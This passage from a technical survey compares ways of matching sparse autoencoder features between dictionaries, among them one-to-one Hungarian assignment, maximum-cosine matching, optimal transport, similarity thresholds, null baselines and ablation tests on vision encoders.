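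This is the linear assignment problem. Three features allow six permutations, and the best one pairs $a_1$ with $b_1$, $a_2$ with $b_2$ and $a_3$ with $b_3$. The total is $0.95 + 0.60 + 0.12 = 1.67$, for a mean of 0.557. Only one pair passes 0.7.

One-to-one assignment pairs $a_1$ with $b_1$, so it pairs $a_2$ with $b_2$ instead. Feature $a_3$ can then no longer be paired with $b_2$, and its similarity falls from 0.25 to 0.12. Feature $a_2$ now counts as unmatched, but B still has a similar feature, with a cosine of 0.90 to $a_2$.

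The assignment with the highest total doesn't always include the best single pair:

| | $d_1$ | $d_2$ |
|---|---|---|
| $c_1$ | 0.90 | 0.85 |
| $c_2$ | 0.85 | 0.10 |

Pairing $c_1$ with $d_1$ gives a cosine of 0.90 but leaves $c_2$ and $d_2$ with 0.10, for a total of 1.00. The other pairing totals $0.85 + 0.85 = 1.70$, so it is the optimal assignment. Both of its pairs pass 0.7, even though $c_1$ is not matched to its nearest neighbour. Cosines like these arise when the four directions lie roughly along an arc in the order $c_2$, $d_1$, $c_1$, $d_2$, with each close to the next but the two ends far apart.

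Maximising the total can also exclude a pair that would pass the threshold. If the four cosines were 0.72 and 0.65 in the first row and 0.60 and 0.10 in the second, the best assignment would use 0.65 and 0.60 and leave out 0.72, so no pair would pass a threshold of 0.7. Setting every cosine below the threshold to zero before computing the assignment prevents this, because those pairs then add nothing to the total.

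### How the Hungarian algorithm finds the best assignment

Trying every permutation is infeasible beyond a few dozen features. The Hungarian algorithm, which Harold Kuhn published in 1955, finds the best one without trying them all. It looks for the complete pairing with the smallest total distance, where the distance between two features is one minus their cosine. It relies on the fact that subtracting a constant from every entry in a row of the distance matrix lowers the total of every complete pairing by the same amount, since each pairing uses exactly one entry from that row. The same is true of columns. The algorithm can therefore keep subtracting without changing which pairing has the smallest total, until every entry in that pairing is zero.

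1. Subtract the smallest entry in each row from that row.
2. Subtract the smallest entry in each column from that column.
3. Cover all the zeros with as few lines as possible, where a line is a whole row or a whole column. If this takes as many lines as there are rows, some set of zeros uses every row and column once. That set is the answer.
4. Otherwise, find the smallest uncovered entry. Subtract it from every uncovered entry, add it to every entry that lies under two lines, and return to step 3.

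For the three-by-three example, the costs and the results of steps 1 and 2 are:

$$\begin{pmatrix} 0.05 & 0.80 & 0.90 \\ 0.10 & 0.40 & 0.85 \\ 0.95 & 0.75 & 0.88 \end{pmatrix} \to \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 0.75 & 0.85 \\ 0 & 0.30 & 0.75 \\ 0.20 & 0 & 0.13 \end{pmatrix} \to \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 0.75 & 0.72 \\ 0 & 0.30 & 0.62 \\ 0.20 & 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix}$$

Two lines, the first column and the third row, cover all the zeros in the last table. Three are needed, and the reason for the shortfall is easy to see: $a_1$ and $a_2$ both have their only zero at $b_1$. The smallest uncovered entry is 0.30, which is what it costs to move $a_2$ from $b_1$ to its next-best option. Moving $a_1$ would cost more than twice as much. Step 4 gives:

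$$\begin{pmatrix} 0 & 0.45 & 0.42 \\ 0 & 0 & 0.32 \\ 0.50 & 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix}$$

Now the diagonal consists of zeros, which gives the assignment found above.

The amounts subtracted also prove that the diagonal pairing is optimal. They total $0.05 + 0.10 + 0.75 + 0.13 + 0.30 = 1.33$. (Step 4 is the same as subtracting 0.30 from the first two rows and adding 0.30 to the first column, which lowers the cost of every complete pairing by 0.30.) No entry in the final table is negative, so every complete pairing has an original cost of at least 1.33, and the diagonal costs exactly $0.05 + 0.40 + 0.88 = 1.33$.

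### Dictionaries of different widths

If one SAE is wider than the other, one-to-one assignment must leave some of the wider SAE's features unmatched. Egendal, Brøndum and colleagues (2024), in *On the Relation Between Autoencoders and Non-negative Matrix Factorization*, state this problem for sets of mutation patterns in cancer genomes. The matching must give each pattern in the smaller set exactly one partner and each pattern in the larger set at most one, while making the total cosine as high as possible. The Hungarian algorithm can solve this if dummy rows whose entries are all equal are added until the table is square. The features paired with dummy rows are the unmatched ones.

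Matching 16,384 features one-to-one with 65,536 leaves at least 49,152 features of the wider SAE unmatched, or 75%, even if the two SAEs learned from the same activations and agree as well as possible. This minimum depends only on the widths. Maximum-cosine matching has no such minimum, but it has the opposite bias, because a feature of the narrow SAE has four times as many candidates as it would in a dictionary of its own size, and many features of the wide SAE may share one partner. Researchers should report matches in both directions.

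### Time and memory

The Hungarian algorithm's worst-case running time grows with the cube of the number of features, so going from 32,768 features to 131,072 multiplies it by 64. The full table of cosines, stored as 32-bit numbers, takes about 4.3 GB for 32,768 features and 69 GB for 131,072. Maximum-cosine matching needs the same cosines, but a program can compute them a few rows at a time and keep only the largest in each row.

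Gerasimov and colleagues say they chose maximum-cosine matching partly because it takes less computation than one-to-one assignment. They trained 96 SAEs and compared each reference SAE with the other 95. They also wanted a score for each feature, and a feature's maximum cosine doesn't depend on the other features' matches.

Several methods approximate the best assignment with less computation. A greedy method takes the highest cosine in the table, removes its row and column, and repeats. If no cosine is negative, its total is always at least half of the best possible, but in the two-by-two example it scores only 1.00 instead of 1.70. Another method keeps only mutual nearest neighbours, pairs in which each feature is the other's best match. This is fast and strict, and in the same example it finds one pair, while the best assignment finds two.

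A better shortcut for counting shared features is to discard every pair below the threshold before matching. Most features should then have few or no candidates left, so the problem splits into many small ones that a program can solve exactly. This also prevents pairs below the threshold from displacing good matches.

### How much the choice matters in practice

Paulo and Belrose prefer one-to-one assignment because they consider it more principled, and they compute it with a standard solver from the Python library SciPy. They solve the problem once for encoder directions and once for decoder directions, and require both solutions to agree on a feature's partner. When they used maximum cosine instead, the fraction of features counted as shared stayed essentially the same.

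The vast majority of features had the same cosine under both methods, which suggests that the assignment matched most of them to their nearest neighbour. A feature's maximum cosine cannot be lower than its assigned cosine, and where it was higher, Paulo and Belrose found that the nearest neighbour, like $b_1$ in the example, was matched to another feature. When they varied the SAEs' width, the number of active features and the length of training, MMCS stayed only slightly above the average assigned cosine, and the two followed very similar trends.

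Gerasimov and colleagues measured the overlap between the two sets of matched features by dividing the number of features in both sets by the number in either, and got 0.978. Any feature that passes the threshold with its assigned partner also passes it with its nearest neighbour, so the maximum-cosine set contains every feature in the one-to-one set. The overlap of 0.978 therefore means that one-to-one assignment lost about 2% of the matches.

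Geometry partly explains why the difference is so small. If two features of A both have a cosine of at least $\theta$ with the same feature of B, their cosine with each other is at least $2\theta^2 - 1$. For $\theta = 0.9$ this is 0.62. Two features of A can therefore both match one feature of B this closely only if they are fairly similar to each other, and a dictionary of mostly near-perpendicular directions shouldn't contain many such pairs. At $\theta = 0.7$ the bound falls to −0.02, so even two perpendicular features of A can match the same feature of B. If that feature lies halfway between them, its cosine with each is 0.707.

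These comparisons all used SAEs of equal width on a single model. There are three situations where the choice should matter more.

Duplicate features are the simplest reason the two methods give different counts. If A has three near-copies of a comma feature and B has one, maximum-cosine matching gives three shared features and one-to-one assignment gives one. Unequal widths have the same effect on a larger scale.

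The third is feature splitting. *A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues, 2024) describes how a feature such as "math" in a small SAE may split into "algebra" and "geometry" in a larger one. If both have a cosine of about 0.75 with "math", maximum-cosine matching counts both as shared, but one-to-one assignment pairs only one with "math" and leaves the other unmatched. A difference in the third decimal place of the cosines may determine which one is paired.

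Both counts are valid because they answer different questions. One-to-one assignment is suited to estimating how many distinct features two dictionaries share, while maximum cosine is better for finding out whether B has anything close to a particular feature of A. Maximum cosine is also the safer starting point for a search for model-specific features, because a feature that fails it has no close direction in the other dictionary, while a feature that fails only the assignment may have a close match that was assigned to another feature.

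### Matching neighbouring layers

One-to-one assignment can also follow features through a single model. Balagansky, Maksimov and Gavrilov (2025), in *Mechanistic Permutability*, introduced a method called SAE Match, which pairs features of SAEs trained at different layers of Gemma 2 using only the SAEs' weights. It minimises the squared distance between the weights of paired features instead of maximising cosine. For decoder columns $u_i$ and $v_j$, the total is:

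$$\sum_i \lVert u_i - v_{\pi(i)} \rVert^2 = \sum_i \lVert u_i \rVert^2 + \sum_j \lVert v_j \rVert^2 - 2 \sum_i u_i \cdot v_{\pi(i)}$$

The first two sums don't depend on the permutation, so minimising squared distance is the same as maximising the total dot product. If all columns have length one, this is ordinary cosine assignment. SAE Match differs because it first changes the lengths.

The Gemma 2 SAEs use the JumpReLU activation function, which gives each feature a learned threshold $\theta_i$, sets any response below it to zero and leaves larger responses unchanged. Balagansky and colleagues fold this threshold into the weights by dividing the encoder row and bias by $\theta_i$, multiplying the decoder column by $\theta_i$, and setting the threshold to 1. The SAE's output stays the same, but the decoder column now has length $\theta_i$ instead of 1. The thresholds tend to grow from layer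 to layer along with the activations, so the folded columns reflect the scale at which each feature operates.

Among candidates in similar directions, folding makes the assignment favour pairs with similarly ranked thresholds, because the total it maximises is now the sum of each pair's cosine multiplied by both thresholds. Suppose each layer has one feature with threshold 1 and one with threshold 3, and all the cosines are equal. Pairing like with like gives a total of $1 \times 1 + 3 \times 3 = 10$ times the shared cosine, while crossing them gives $1 \times 3 + 3 \times 1 = 6$ times.

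Balagansky and colleagues had a language model compare written descriptions of the paired features and label each pair as the same, possibly the same or different. Folding improved the results. The model labeled almost no pairs as the same in the first ten or so layers, but the share rose in later layers. They attribute the failures in early layers mainly to differences between layers in how many features are active at once.

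Balagansky and colleagues also tested the pairs by skipping a layer. They encoded the activation before the layer, moved each feature's activation to its partner's position, and decoded the result with the next SAE. This approximated the next activation reasonably well after the 10th layer. In earlier layers it explained less variance than simply encoding and decoding the original activation, so matching made the approximation worse there.

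#### The shared seed

According to Paulo and Belrose, SAE Match's success probably depended on Gemma Scope's shared random seed. If feature 512 starts with the same direction at layers 19 and 20, the two directions may well remain similar after training. The correspondence that SAE Match finds would then come partly from the initial weights, and the method might do much worse on SAEs with separate seeds. The high match rates between a model and its pruned copy, whose SAEs probably also shared a seed, suggest that this effect may be strong when the activations are similar too.

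Features don't keep their numbers from layer to layer, so pairing them by number doesn't work. Balagansky and colleagues tried this as a baseline and got a high error for all the SAEs' weights. They also print eight example pairs from layers 19 and 20, and the two numbers differ in every pair, including feature 5354 with 549 and feature 709 with 14592.

This weakens the objection but doesn't settle it, because a sizeable minority of features could stay in place even when the average error is high, and eight examples are too few to rule that out. An easy check would be to count the features that the assignment pairs with the same index in the other SAE. A random permutation leaves one feature in place on average, whatever the width, so even a few hundred would be clear evidence of the shared initialization. Retraining the SAEs from different seeds would be a better test.

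### Matching by relations within each dictionary

Linear assignment scores every pair separately, so it ignores how features relate to others in their own dictionary. If A has a tight cluster of animal features, one would expect their partners in B to form a cluster too. Kurochkin, Aksenov and colleagues (2025), in *Kronecker Factorization Improves Efficiency and Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders*, build this into the matching. With $x_i$ and $y_j$ as the feature directions of the two dictionaries, their objective amounts to:

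$$\max_{\pi} \sum_{i,j} (x_i \cdot x_j)\,(y_{\pi(i)} \cdot y_{\pi(j)})$$

The sum is large when features that are similar in A have partners that are similar in B. This is a quadratic assignment problem, because the value of each pairing depends on all the others.

The formula contains no dot product between an $x$ and a $y$, so rotating either model's activation space would leave its value unchanged, and the two spaces can have different numbers of dimensions. In principle, it could match features between independently trained models without first fitting a map between their spaces. Kurochkin and colleagues use it only to compare SAEs with 256 features to a small artificial network whose features they know.

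Relations alone are often not enough to determine which feature is which. Suppose A has features for dogs, cats and Python code, where dogs and cats have a cosine of 0.5 and the other cosines are zero. If B has the same three features with the same cosines, the objective correctly pairs A's animal features with B's animal features, but pairing dogs with cats and cats with dogs scores the same as the correct matching. This ambiguity occurs throughout dictionaries of nearly perpendicular directions, because most of the cosines are close to zero.

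The problem is also much harder to solve, and no known algorithm finds the best answer efficiently in general. Kurochkin and colleagues use an approximation that starts with every feature spread evenly over all possible partners. Each round calculates which changes would improve the score fastest, solves a linear assignment problem to choose a direction, and moves the matching part of the way there. The final result is rounded to a permutation. Each round takes at least as much computation as ordinary one-to-one assignment, and the final answer may not be the best one.

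### Optimal transport

Optimal transport is the mathematics of moving a quantity from one set of places to another at the lowest total cost. Researchers have applied it to SAE features in two ways, which differ in what they transport.

In *Semantic Optimal Transport for Sparse Autoencoder Feature Matching and Circuit Compression*, Cao, Do and Thai (2026) use optimal transport to measure the distance between two individual features. They represent each feature by the tokens on which it fires most strongly, with more weight on stronger activations. To compare features from two layers, they look up the activation vectors for both sets of tokens at one of the layers. The distance is the least total movement of weight needed to turn one weighted set of vectors into the other. Two features can therefore be close without firing on the same tokens, as long as the model represents those tokens similarly.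 They then match each feature to its nearest neighbour, so several features may still share a partner.

To evaluate the method, Cao and colleagues had a language model write captions for both features in a pair and judge whether they were similar. The percentages of similar pairs, from 100 sampled pairs in each setting, were:

| | GPT-2, layers 5 and 6 | Gemma-2-2B, layers 12 and 13 | GPT-2, layers 0 and 11 | Gemma-2-2B, layers 0 and 25 |
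|---|---|---|---|---|
| Optimal transport | 68.2 | 58.6 | 17.2 | 34.8 |
| Decoder cosine | 66.2 | 20.4 | 12.4 | 8.4 |
| SAE Match | 55.6 | 17.2 | 10.0 | 8.0 |

The gain is small for neighbouring layers of GPT-2 and large for Gemma. One likely reason is that the GPT-2 SAEs were trained on the residual stream, which carries most of its content to the next layer. The Gemma SAEs were trained on the output of a single MLP block, and there is no reason to expect the next block to output the same directions.

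The captions also somewhat favour the new method, because the language model wrote them from the tokens that activate each feature, and the method uses the same information. When Cao and colleagues replaced features with their partners and measured Gemma's prediction loss, the methods gave almost the same result, with losses of 2.74784 for optimal transport and 2.74774 for decoder cosine between layers 12 and 13. That test may be too insensitive. Features for single-digit addition provide better evidence, because the sums that activate them show what they mean. Volunteers ranked the matches for these features without knowing which method had produced them, and clearly preferred the ones from optimal transport.

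For distant layers, Balagansky and colleagues propose a shortcut of matching each layer to the next and chaining the results. In the same experiments, chaining from layer 5 to layer 11 of GPT-2 lowered SAE Match's accuracy to 6.8%, from 22.2% with direct matching. A drop would be expected if errors accumulate. If each of the six steps were right 55.6% of the time, independently of the others, only about 3% of chains would be right at every step. Chaining did better than direct matching in one of the four long-range comparisons, between layers 12 and 25 of Gemma, but accuracy was low with both methods.

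Suvorikova, Latypov and colleagues (2026), in *When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?*, apply optimal transport to whole dictionaries. Each feature gets a weight $a_j$ or $b_k$ equal to its share of its SAE's total squared activation. A transport plan $P$ then divides each feature's weight among the features of the other SAE, with $P_{jk}$ as the amount that goes from $j$ to $k$. The rows of $P$ must add up to A's weights and the columns to B's. The best plan minimises

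$$\sum_{j,k} c_{jk} P_{jk} + \varepsilon\, \mathrm{KL}(P \,\|\, a \otimes b)$$

where $c_{jk}$ is low for similar features. The second term is a penalty that favours spreading the weight around and makes the solution unique. A method called Sinkhorn iteration finds it by rescaling the rows and columns of a table in turn until all the sums are right.

This allows a feature to have several partners without counting any of them twice. Suppose "math" in one SAE fires exactly when either "algebra" or "geometry" fires in the other, with the same strength, and that "algebra" accounts for 60% of the squared activation of "math". In the idealised case that Suvorikova and colleagues analyse, with no other features competing, the plan sends 60% of the weight of "math" to "algebra" and 40% to "geometry". One-to-one assignment would leave one of them out. Requiring a similarity of at least 0.7 between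 the features' activations would also leave out "geometry", whose similarity to "math" is $\sqrt{0.4} \approx 0.63$, but keep "algebra", at $\sqrt{0.6} \approx 0.77$.

If every feature has the same weight, the dictionaries have equal widths and there is no spreading penalty, the lowest transport cost equals that of the best one-to-one assignment. Transport therefore generalises assignment. Both share a weakness, which is that all of a feature's weight must be matched even if the other dictionary has nothing similar. To deal with this, Suvorikova and colleagues also report how much of a feature's weight goes to partners below a chosen cost.

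Unequal weights can also make a matched feature look unmatched. If the same feature carries 2% of the total weight in A and 1% in B, at least half of its weight in A has to go to other features, even if the match is perfect. A low transported share can therefore mean that a feature is active to a different degree in the two SAEs, so one also has to check its highest similarity to any single feature before calling it unmatched.

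## What counts as a match

Maximum-cosine matching and one-to-one assignment both pair features even when the two dictionaries have nothing in common, since every row of a cosine table has a largest entry and every square table has a best assignment. Researchers therefore count a pair as shared only if its similarity exceeds a threshold. The number of shared features depends on that threshold, on whether encoder directions must also pass it, and on which features are included in the count.

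### The 0.7 threshold

The usual threshold is a cosine of 0.7. Paulo and Belrose chose it after plotting the share of matched features against the threshold, and Gerasimov and colleagues took it from earlier work by Leask and colleagues. This threshold is fairly loose, since a cosine of 0.7 is an angle of about 46 degrees and, because $0.7^2 = 0.49$, slightly more than half of each direction's squared length is perpendicular to the other.

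One reason to choose a cosine threshold near 0.7 is that a feature cannot match two perpendicular features above 0.707. However, related features are often less than 90 degrees apart. *When can an interpretability claim be trusted?* (Tajfar and Tajfar, 2026) gives the general rule that if the two closest features in a dictionary are $\theta$ apart, a match is certain to be unique only above $\cos(\theta/2)$. For features 60 degrees apart, that is 0.87.

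Any fixed threshold also makes the result for a single feature fragile. Tajfar and Tajfar trained small dictionaries from three seeds on synthetic data with known features, and counted a feature as recovered if its cosine similarity with some learned direction passed a threshold. (Their threshold is stricter than 0.7. It is at least 0.87 unless all the true features are more than 90 degrees apart.) For 55% of the features, the result changed with the seed. The average of the features' best cosines, which needs no threshold, changed by at most 0.0054. They argue from this for scores without thresholds, but an average can stay the same while the cosines of individual features rise and fall, so it can't be used to identify which features the dictionaries share. The paper includes no tests on real language models, and AI agents drafted its proofs and experiment code.

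Reporting the matched share at several thresholds is an easy improvement. *PhysSAE* (2026), a study of SAEs for neural networks that solve physics equations, reports it at 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9. Its mean cosine similarity after one-to-one assignment was only about 0.35, so most of its pairs must be well below all three thresholds.

Paulo and Belrose give examples of feature pairs from a language model at different levels of similarity. They had a language model describe the text on which each feature fires. In a pair with a similarity of 0.97, both features fire on adverbs of frequency such as "often". At 0.75, both fire on percent signs. At 0.44, one fires on abbreviations in legal citations and the other on punctuation. These pairs are not a fair sample, because Paulo and Belrose picked pairs above 0.7 where both descriptions worked well and pairs below 0.7 where only one did.

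### Requiring the encoder and decoder to agree

Paulo and Belrose use a stricter rule than a single threshold. Besides requiring their encoder and decoder assignments to agree on a feature's partner, they require both cosines to be at least 0.7. For example:

| | Partner by decoder | Partner by encoder | Shared? |
|---|---|---|---|
| $a_1$ | $b_4$ (0.88) | $b_4$ (0.75) | Yes |
| $a_2$ | $b_7$ (0.91) | $b_2$ (0.72) | No, the partners differ |
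| $a_3$ | $b_9$ (0.82) | $b_9$ (0.58) | No, the encoder cosine is too low |

A rule based on decoder directions alone would count all three.

Agreement between the two assignments is itself evidence of a good match, because unrelated assignments would give a feature the same partner only about once in 32,768 times in an SAE of that width. The two aren't fully independent, since a feature's encoder and decoder directions often start out identical, but disagreement is still a strong sign of a poor match. The average similarity was 0.72 for features with the same partner in both assignments and 0.33 for the rest. With an average of 0.72, many of the agreeing pairs must be below or barely above 0.7, so the 0.7 threshold excludes some features that pass the agreement test.

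*Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* (2026) reports both a loose and a strict score. The loose score is the fraction of features whose nearest neighbour has a decoder cosine above 0.7, and the strict score follows Paulo and Belrose. It would help if reporting both were standard practice, because two papers that both mention a threshold of 0.7 may use very different criteria.

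Three smaller choices can change the result as well:

- **Sign.** *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders* uses absolute cosines, so a feature can match one that points in exactly the opposite direction. Opposite directions are different features, so this can produce false matches.
- **Units.** The vectors $(0.6, 0.8)$ and $(0.8, -0.6)$ are perpendicular, but if the first coordinate is ten times larger they become $(6, 0.8)$ and $(8, -0.6)$, with a cosine of 0.98. Some researchers rescale activations before training, so they should say in which units they compare directions. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) uses signed cosines in the original activation units.
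- **Dead features.** Some features in a trained SAE never fire, and their directions mean little. If 20% of the features in each SAE are dead and a researcher includes them, the matched share will be at most about 80% even if all the live features match. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* matches only features that fire on its test data. *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders* has a filter that needs no data, and keeps only features whose own encoder and decoder directions have a cosine above 0.1.

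### How similar random directions are

To interpret a cosine of 0.33, we need to know the typical size of the cosine between unrelated directions. If $v$ is a feature's unit direction in $d$ dimensions and $u$ is a unit vector drawn at random, we can choose the axes so that $v$ lies along the first one. The cosine between $u$ and $v$ is then $u$'s first coordinate. The squares of $u$'s coordinates add up to 1 and the coordinates all have the same distribution, so each square is $1/d$ on average. The cosine has mean zero by symmetry, so its standard deviation is $1/\sqrt{d}$. For large $d$, it is approximately normally distributed.

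The chance that a cosine like this exceeds some value $t$ is roughly $e^{-dt^2/2}$. With $n$ random candidates, about $n e^{-dt^2/2}$ of them exceed $t$. The best candidate should be near the value of $t$ that only one candidate exceeds, which gives the estimate used earlier for MMCS:

$$n\,e^{-dt^2/2} = 1 \quad\Longrightarrow\quad t = \sqrt{\frac{2 \ln n}{d}}$$

The estimate of 0.16 for 32,768 features in 768 dimensions is slightly too high, because it leaves out a factor that makes the tail thinner. The true average is about 0.15. The dictionary's width has little effect because the estimate depends on the logarithm of the width. Quadrupling the number of features raises the estimate only from 0.16 to 0.18, while halving the number of dimensions raises it to 0.23.

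These are the dimensions of the main SAEs that Paulo and Belrose trained on Pythia-160m. Features whose encoder and decoder partners disagreed had an average similarity of 0.33, about twice the chance level. Even features that fail the test, then, usually resemble something in the other dictionary more than random directions would. By the same formula, one would need more than $10^{80}$ random directions in 768 dimensions to expect one with a cosine of 0.7 or more.

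Liu derived the chance level more exactly, from the distribution of the largest of many random dot products, and the predictions were within 0.03% of simulated values for 128 to 1,024 dimensions. Dividing a score by this chance level shows whether it is better than random, but these ratios aren't comparable across models. In 128 dimensions, where Liu's chance level is about 0.30, even a perfect score of 1 is only 3.3 times random. For Pythia-410m, which has 1,024 dimensions, Liu reports scores of 4.3 to 4.7 times random after enough training. With 8,000 features, for example, the chance level in 1,024 dimensions is about 0.12, so 4.7 times random would be a cosine of 0.56. That is lower than the 0.73 Liu found in 128 dimensions, which was 2.44 times random.

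### Activations that are not evenly spread

The formula assumes that all directions are equally likely, but real activations vary much more along some directions than others. An SAE lowers its loss by reconstructing the directions with the most variance, so the features of any two SAEs tend to lie in the same part of the space. Those features will look more alike than random directions in $d$ dimensions, even if the two SAEs have no features in common.

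The effect can be large enough to make a threshold of 0.7 meaningless. Suppose all the features of both SAEs lie in the same 20-dimensional subspace of a 768-dimensional space. The best of 32,768 random directions in that subspace has a cosine of about 0.77 with a given feature, so most features would pass the threshold by chance. The short formula fails here, giving a value above 1. Real activations are generally not this extreme, but how close a given layer comes can only be determined by measuring it.

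The remedy is an empirical null, which means running the same matching procedure on a dictionary that has no real features in common with the first and recording the scores. There are several ways to make one:

- A random dictionary consists of random unit vectors. This gives the same result as the formula, and accounts only for the width and the number of dimensions.
- A shuffled dictionary takes a trained dictionary and shuffles each coordinate's values among the features. Each coordinate keeps its typical size, but the combinations of coordinates that made up the features are gone.
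- A covariance-matched dictionary comes from an SAE trained on artificial activations, drawn from a normal distribution with the same covariance as the real ones. The covariance records how much the activations vary in each direction and nothing else about their structure, so whatever similarity remains comes from the crowding.

The covariance-matched version is the most demanding because it reproduces the crowding. Any null has to go through the same search for the best partner as the real features. Randomly re-pairing the features of two trained SAEs gives a much lower score than searching for the best match among unrelated features, so a comparison with random pairs makes the real matches look better than they are. A related control, an SAE trained on a transformer with random weights, helps test how much of a dictionary depends on what the model has learned.

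### When training stops too early

*Reconstruction Converges Before Decoder Reproducibility in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), which also appeared as *Null-Calibrated Evaluation of Sparse Autoencoder Decoder Reproducibility*, compares each similarity score with a random-dictionary null designed for that score. It also accounts for dependence between scores from different pairs of seeds. Five SAEs form ten pairs, but each SAE appears in four of them, so treating the ten scores as independent measurements would make the results look more certain than they are.

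In runs with limited compute on a stored set of activations, reconstruction appeared to have converged while the similarity between two SAEs' decoder directions was still within 1.5% of the null. If the null were 0.150, the score would be at most about 0.152. By this measure, the two SAEs were no more alike than two sets of random vectors, even though both seemed fully trained. Longer training raised the agreement between decoders first, and agreement in when features fire and what they do improved later.

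Liu's work supports the same conclusion and also shows that high scores can mislead. Some training recipes periodically reset dead features. In one such run, the mean maximum cosine rose to 0.888 at epoch 10 and then fell below the level of SAEs trained without resets. A researcher who stopped at epoch 10 would have reported excellent agreement, but the training procedure had produced it. A match rate is therefore hard to interpret unless it has levelled off with further training.

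Good reconstruction and readable features can't replace these checks. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports that on synthetic data with known features, SAEs explained 71% of the variance but recovered only 9% of the features. On real activations, the paper compares fully trained SAEs with baselines whose directions or activation patterns are constrained to random values. The baselines scored 0.87 for interpretability, against 0.90 for the fully trained SAEs, and came equally close on two other standard tests. So a feature can have a convincing description even if its direction is arbitrary.

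### Testing matches by ablation

Even a cosine well above the null only establishes that two features add similar directions to the reconstruction. They may do so on different inputs. Li (2026), in *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds*, tested whether matched features have the same effect on the model. The experiments used DINOv2 and SigLIP, two vision encoders that cut an image into patches and represent each patch as a vector, much as a language model does with tokens. For each of three settings, Li took these steps:

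1. Train five SAEs on the same layer from different seeds, using 4,000 photographs.
2. Sample 128 features from each SAE and find their partners in each of the other four, using one-to-one assignment on decoder cosines. This gives $5 \times 128 \times 4 = 2{,}560$ pairs.
3. Ablate one feature, which means subtracting its contribution from every token at that layer, then run the rest of the encoder and record how much the output changes. Call this change $\delta$.
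4. Do the same with the feature's partner, using the partner's own activations, to get $\delta'$.
5. Compute the output error over 500 images that weren't used for training:

$$\epsilon = \frac{\sum \lVert \delta' - \delta \rVert^2}{\sum \lVert \delta \rVert^2}$$

The error is 0 if the two ablations have identical effects and 1 if ablating the partner does nothing. A pair passes if its error is at most 0.25, which is the error of a partner whose effect is in the right direction but half the size. Li calls a match strong if its decoder cosine and encoder cosine both exceed 0.7, and weak otherwise. This is close to Paulo and Belrose's rule, but it doesn't require that a separate encoder assignment choose the same partner.

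| | DINOv2, layer 6 | SigLIP, layer 11 | DINOv2, layer 11 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Features per SAE | 6,144 | 6,144 | 3,072 |
| Features active per token | 552 | 223 | 76 |
| Pairs that passed, of 2,560 | 304 (12%) | 1,057 (41%) | 1,790 (70%) |
| Strong matches that passed | 304 of 512 (59%) | 1,057 of 1,338 (79%) | 1,790 of 2,016 (89%) |
| Weak matches that passed | 0 of 2,048 | 0 of 1,222 | 0 of 544 |

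None of the weak matches passed the test in these three settings, although 3 of 1,259 did in a fourth setting that Li used to develop it. Failing the 0.7 rule therefore reliably indicated that the partner would not have the same effect, but passing it was much less informative, since between 11% and 41% of strong matches had clearly different effects.

The bound of 0.25 is also a choice, though Li fixed it before running the three settings. At layer 6 of DINOv2, 7.5% of pairs would pass with a bound of 0.1 and 16.3% with a bound of 0.5. The share of passing pairs differs much more between settings, but the cause is unclear because the layer, encoder, width and number of active features all vary. The SAEs with the most active features per token had the fewest passing pairs, but three settings are too few to separate the effects of these variables.

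Some features also seem more likely than others to pass with every seed. At layer 6 of DINOv2, 50 of the 640 sampled features (8%) passed with their partners in all four other SAEs. Almost none would have done so if each pair had an independent 12% chance of passing. At layer 11, 368 of 640 (58%) passed with all four, compared with the 24% expected under independence. A match found in several SAEs is therefore much more trustworthy than a match found in one.

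### Controls for the ablation test

Li also ran the test on three kinds of pairs that should fail. First, Li trained SAEs whose decoder directions stayed at their random starting values, so they could learn only when each feature should fire. None of the 3,200 pairs with these SAEs passed in any setting. Second, Li trained SAEs on the covariance-matched null described above, normally distributed noise with the same covariance as the real activations. None of 2,560 pairs passed for SigLIP, and one did for layer 11 of DINOv2. Third, Li kept the trained SAEs but swapped the partners among the sampled features, and none of the 4,608 pairs passed.

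These controls make it very unlikely that the real matches passed by chance, but they have gaps. The SAEs with random directions had at least twice as many active features as the trained ones and reconstructed the activations less well, so they differed in more than their directions. Li didn't train the noise SAEs for layer 6 of DINOv2, where the fewest real pairs passed.

Two further checks used altered copies of the trained SAEs. In one, Li reordered and rescaled the features without changing the SAE's behaviour, and all 640 pairs passed, as they should. In the other, Li kept the decoder directions fixed but shuffled the encoder directions among the features. Each feature then had a partner with a decoder cosine of exactly 1 that fired on different tokens. None of these 640 pairs passed, because matching decoder directions are not enough if the features fire at different times.

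Li also tested whether a feature might lack a single partner because the other SAE splits it across several features. For each feature, Li fitted a weighted combination of all the features in the other SAE and ablated that instead. Only slightly more pairs passed, for instance 345 instead of 304 at layer 6 of DINOv2, and at most 11 of the weak matches passed in any setting. So most weak matches in these SAEs are not simply split features.

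In principle, though, two dictionaries can be equivalent as a whole without having any similar features. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* proves this for data that lie along a single line. For example, suppose every activation is a multiple of $(1, 0, 0)$. One SAE can use the directions $(0.5, 0.87, 0)$ and $(0.5, -0.87, 0)$, which add up to $(1, 0, 0)$. Another can use $(0.5, 0, 0.87)$ and $(0.5, 0, -0.87)$. Both reconstruct the data perfectly, but every cosine between their features is 0.25, and tilting the directions further from the line brings it as close to 0 as one likes. An L1 penalty discourages such solutions because the two feature activations add up to twice the activation of a single feature along the line.

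### Why a close direction isn't enough

Running the rest of the encoder for every ablation is slow, so Li looked for a way to predict the result from the layer where the ablation takes place. The idea is to compare what the two features add to the tokens there. Let $z_t$ and $z'_t$ be their activations at token $t$, and $d$ and $d'$ their decoder directions, each of length one. The squared difference between their contributions, relative to the size of the first feature's contribution, is

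$$\frac{\sum_t \lVert z'_t d' - z_t d \rVert^2}{\sum_t z_t^2} = \frac{\sum_t z_t^2 + \sum_t z_t'^2 - 2\,(d \cdot d') \sum_t z_t z'_t}{\sum_t z_t^2} = 1 + r^2 - 2rc\rho$$

Li calls this the layer error. It depends on three numbers:

- $c$ is the decoder cosine, $d \cdot d'$.
- $\rho$ is the cosine between the two lists of activations, which is 1 if the features fire on the same tokens in the same proportions.
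- $r$ is the overall strength of the partner's activations divided by that of the first feature.

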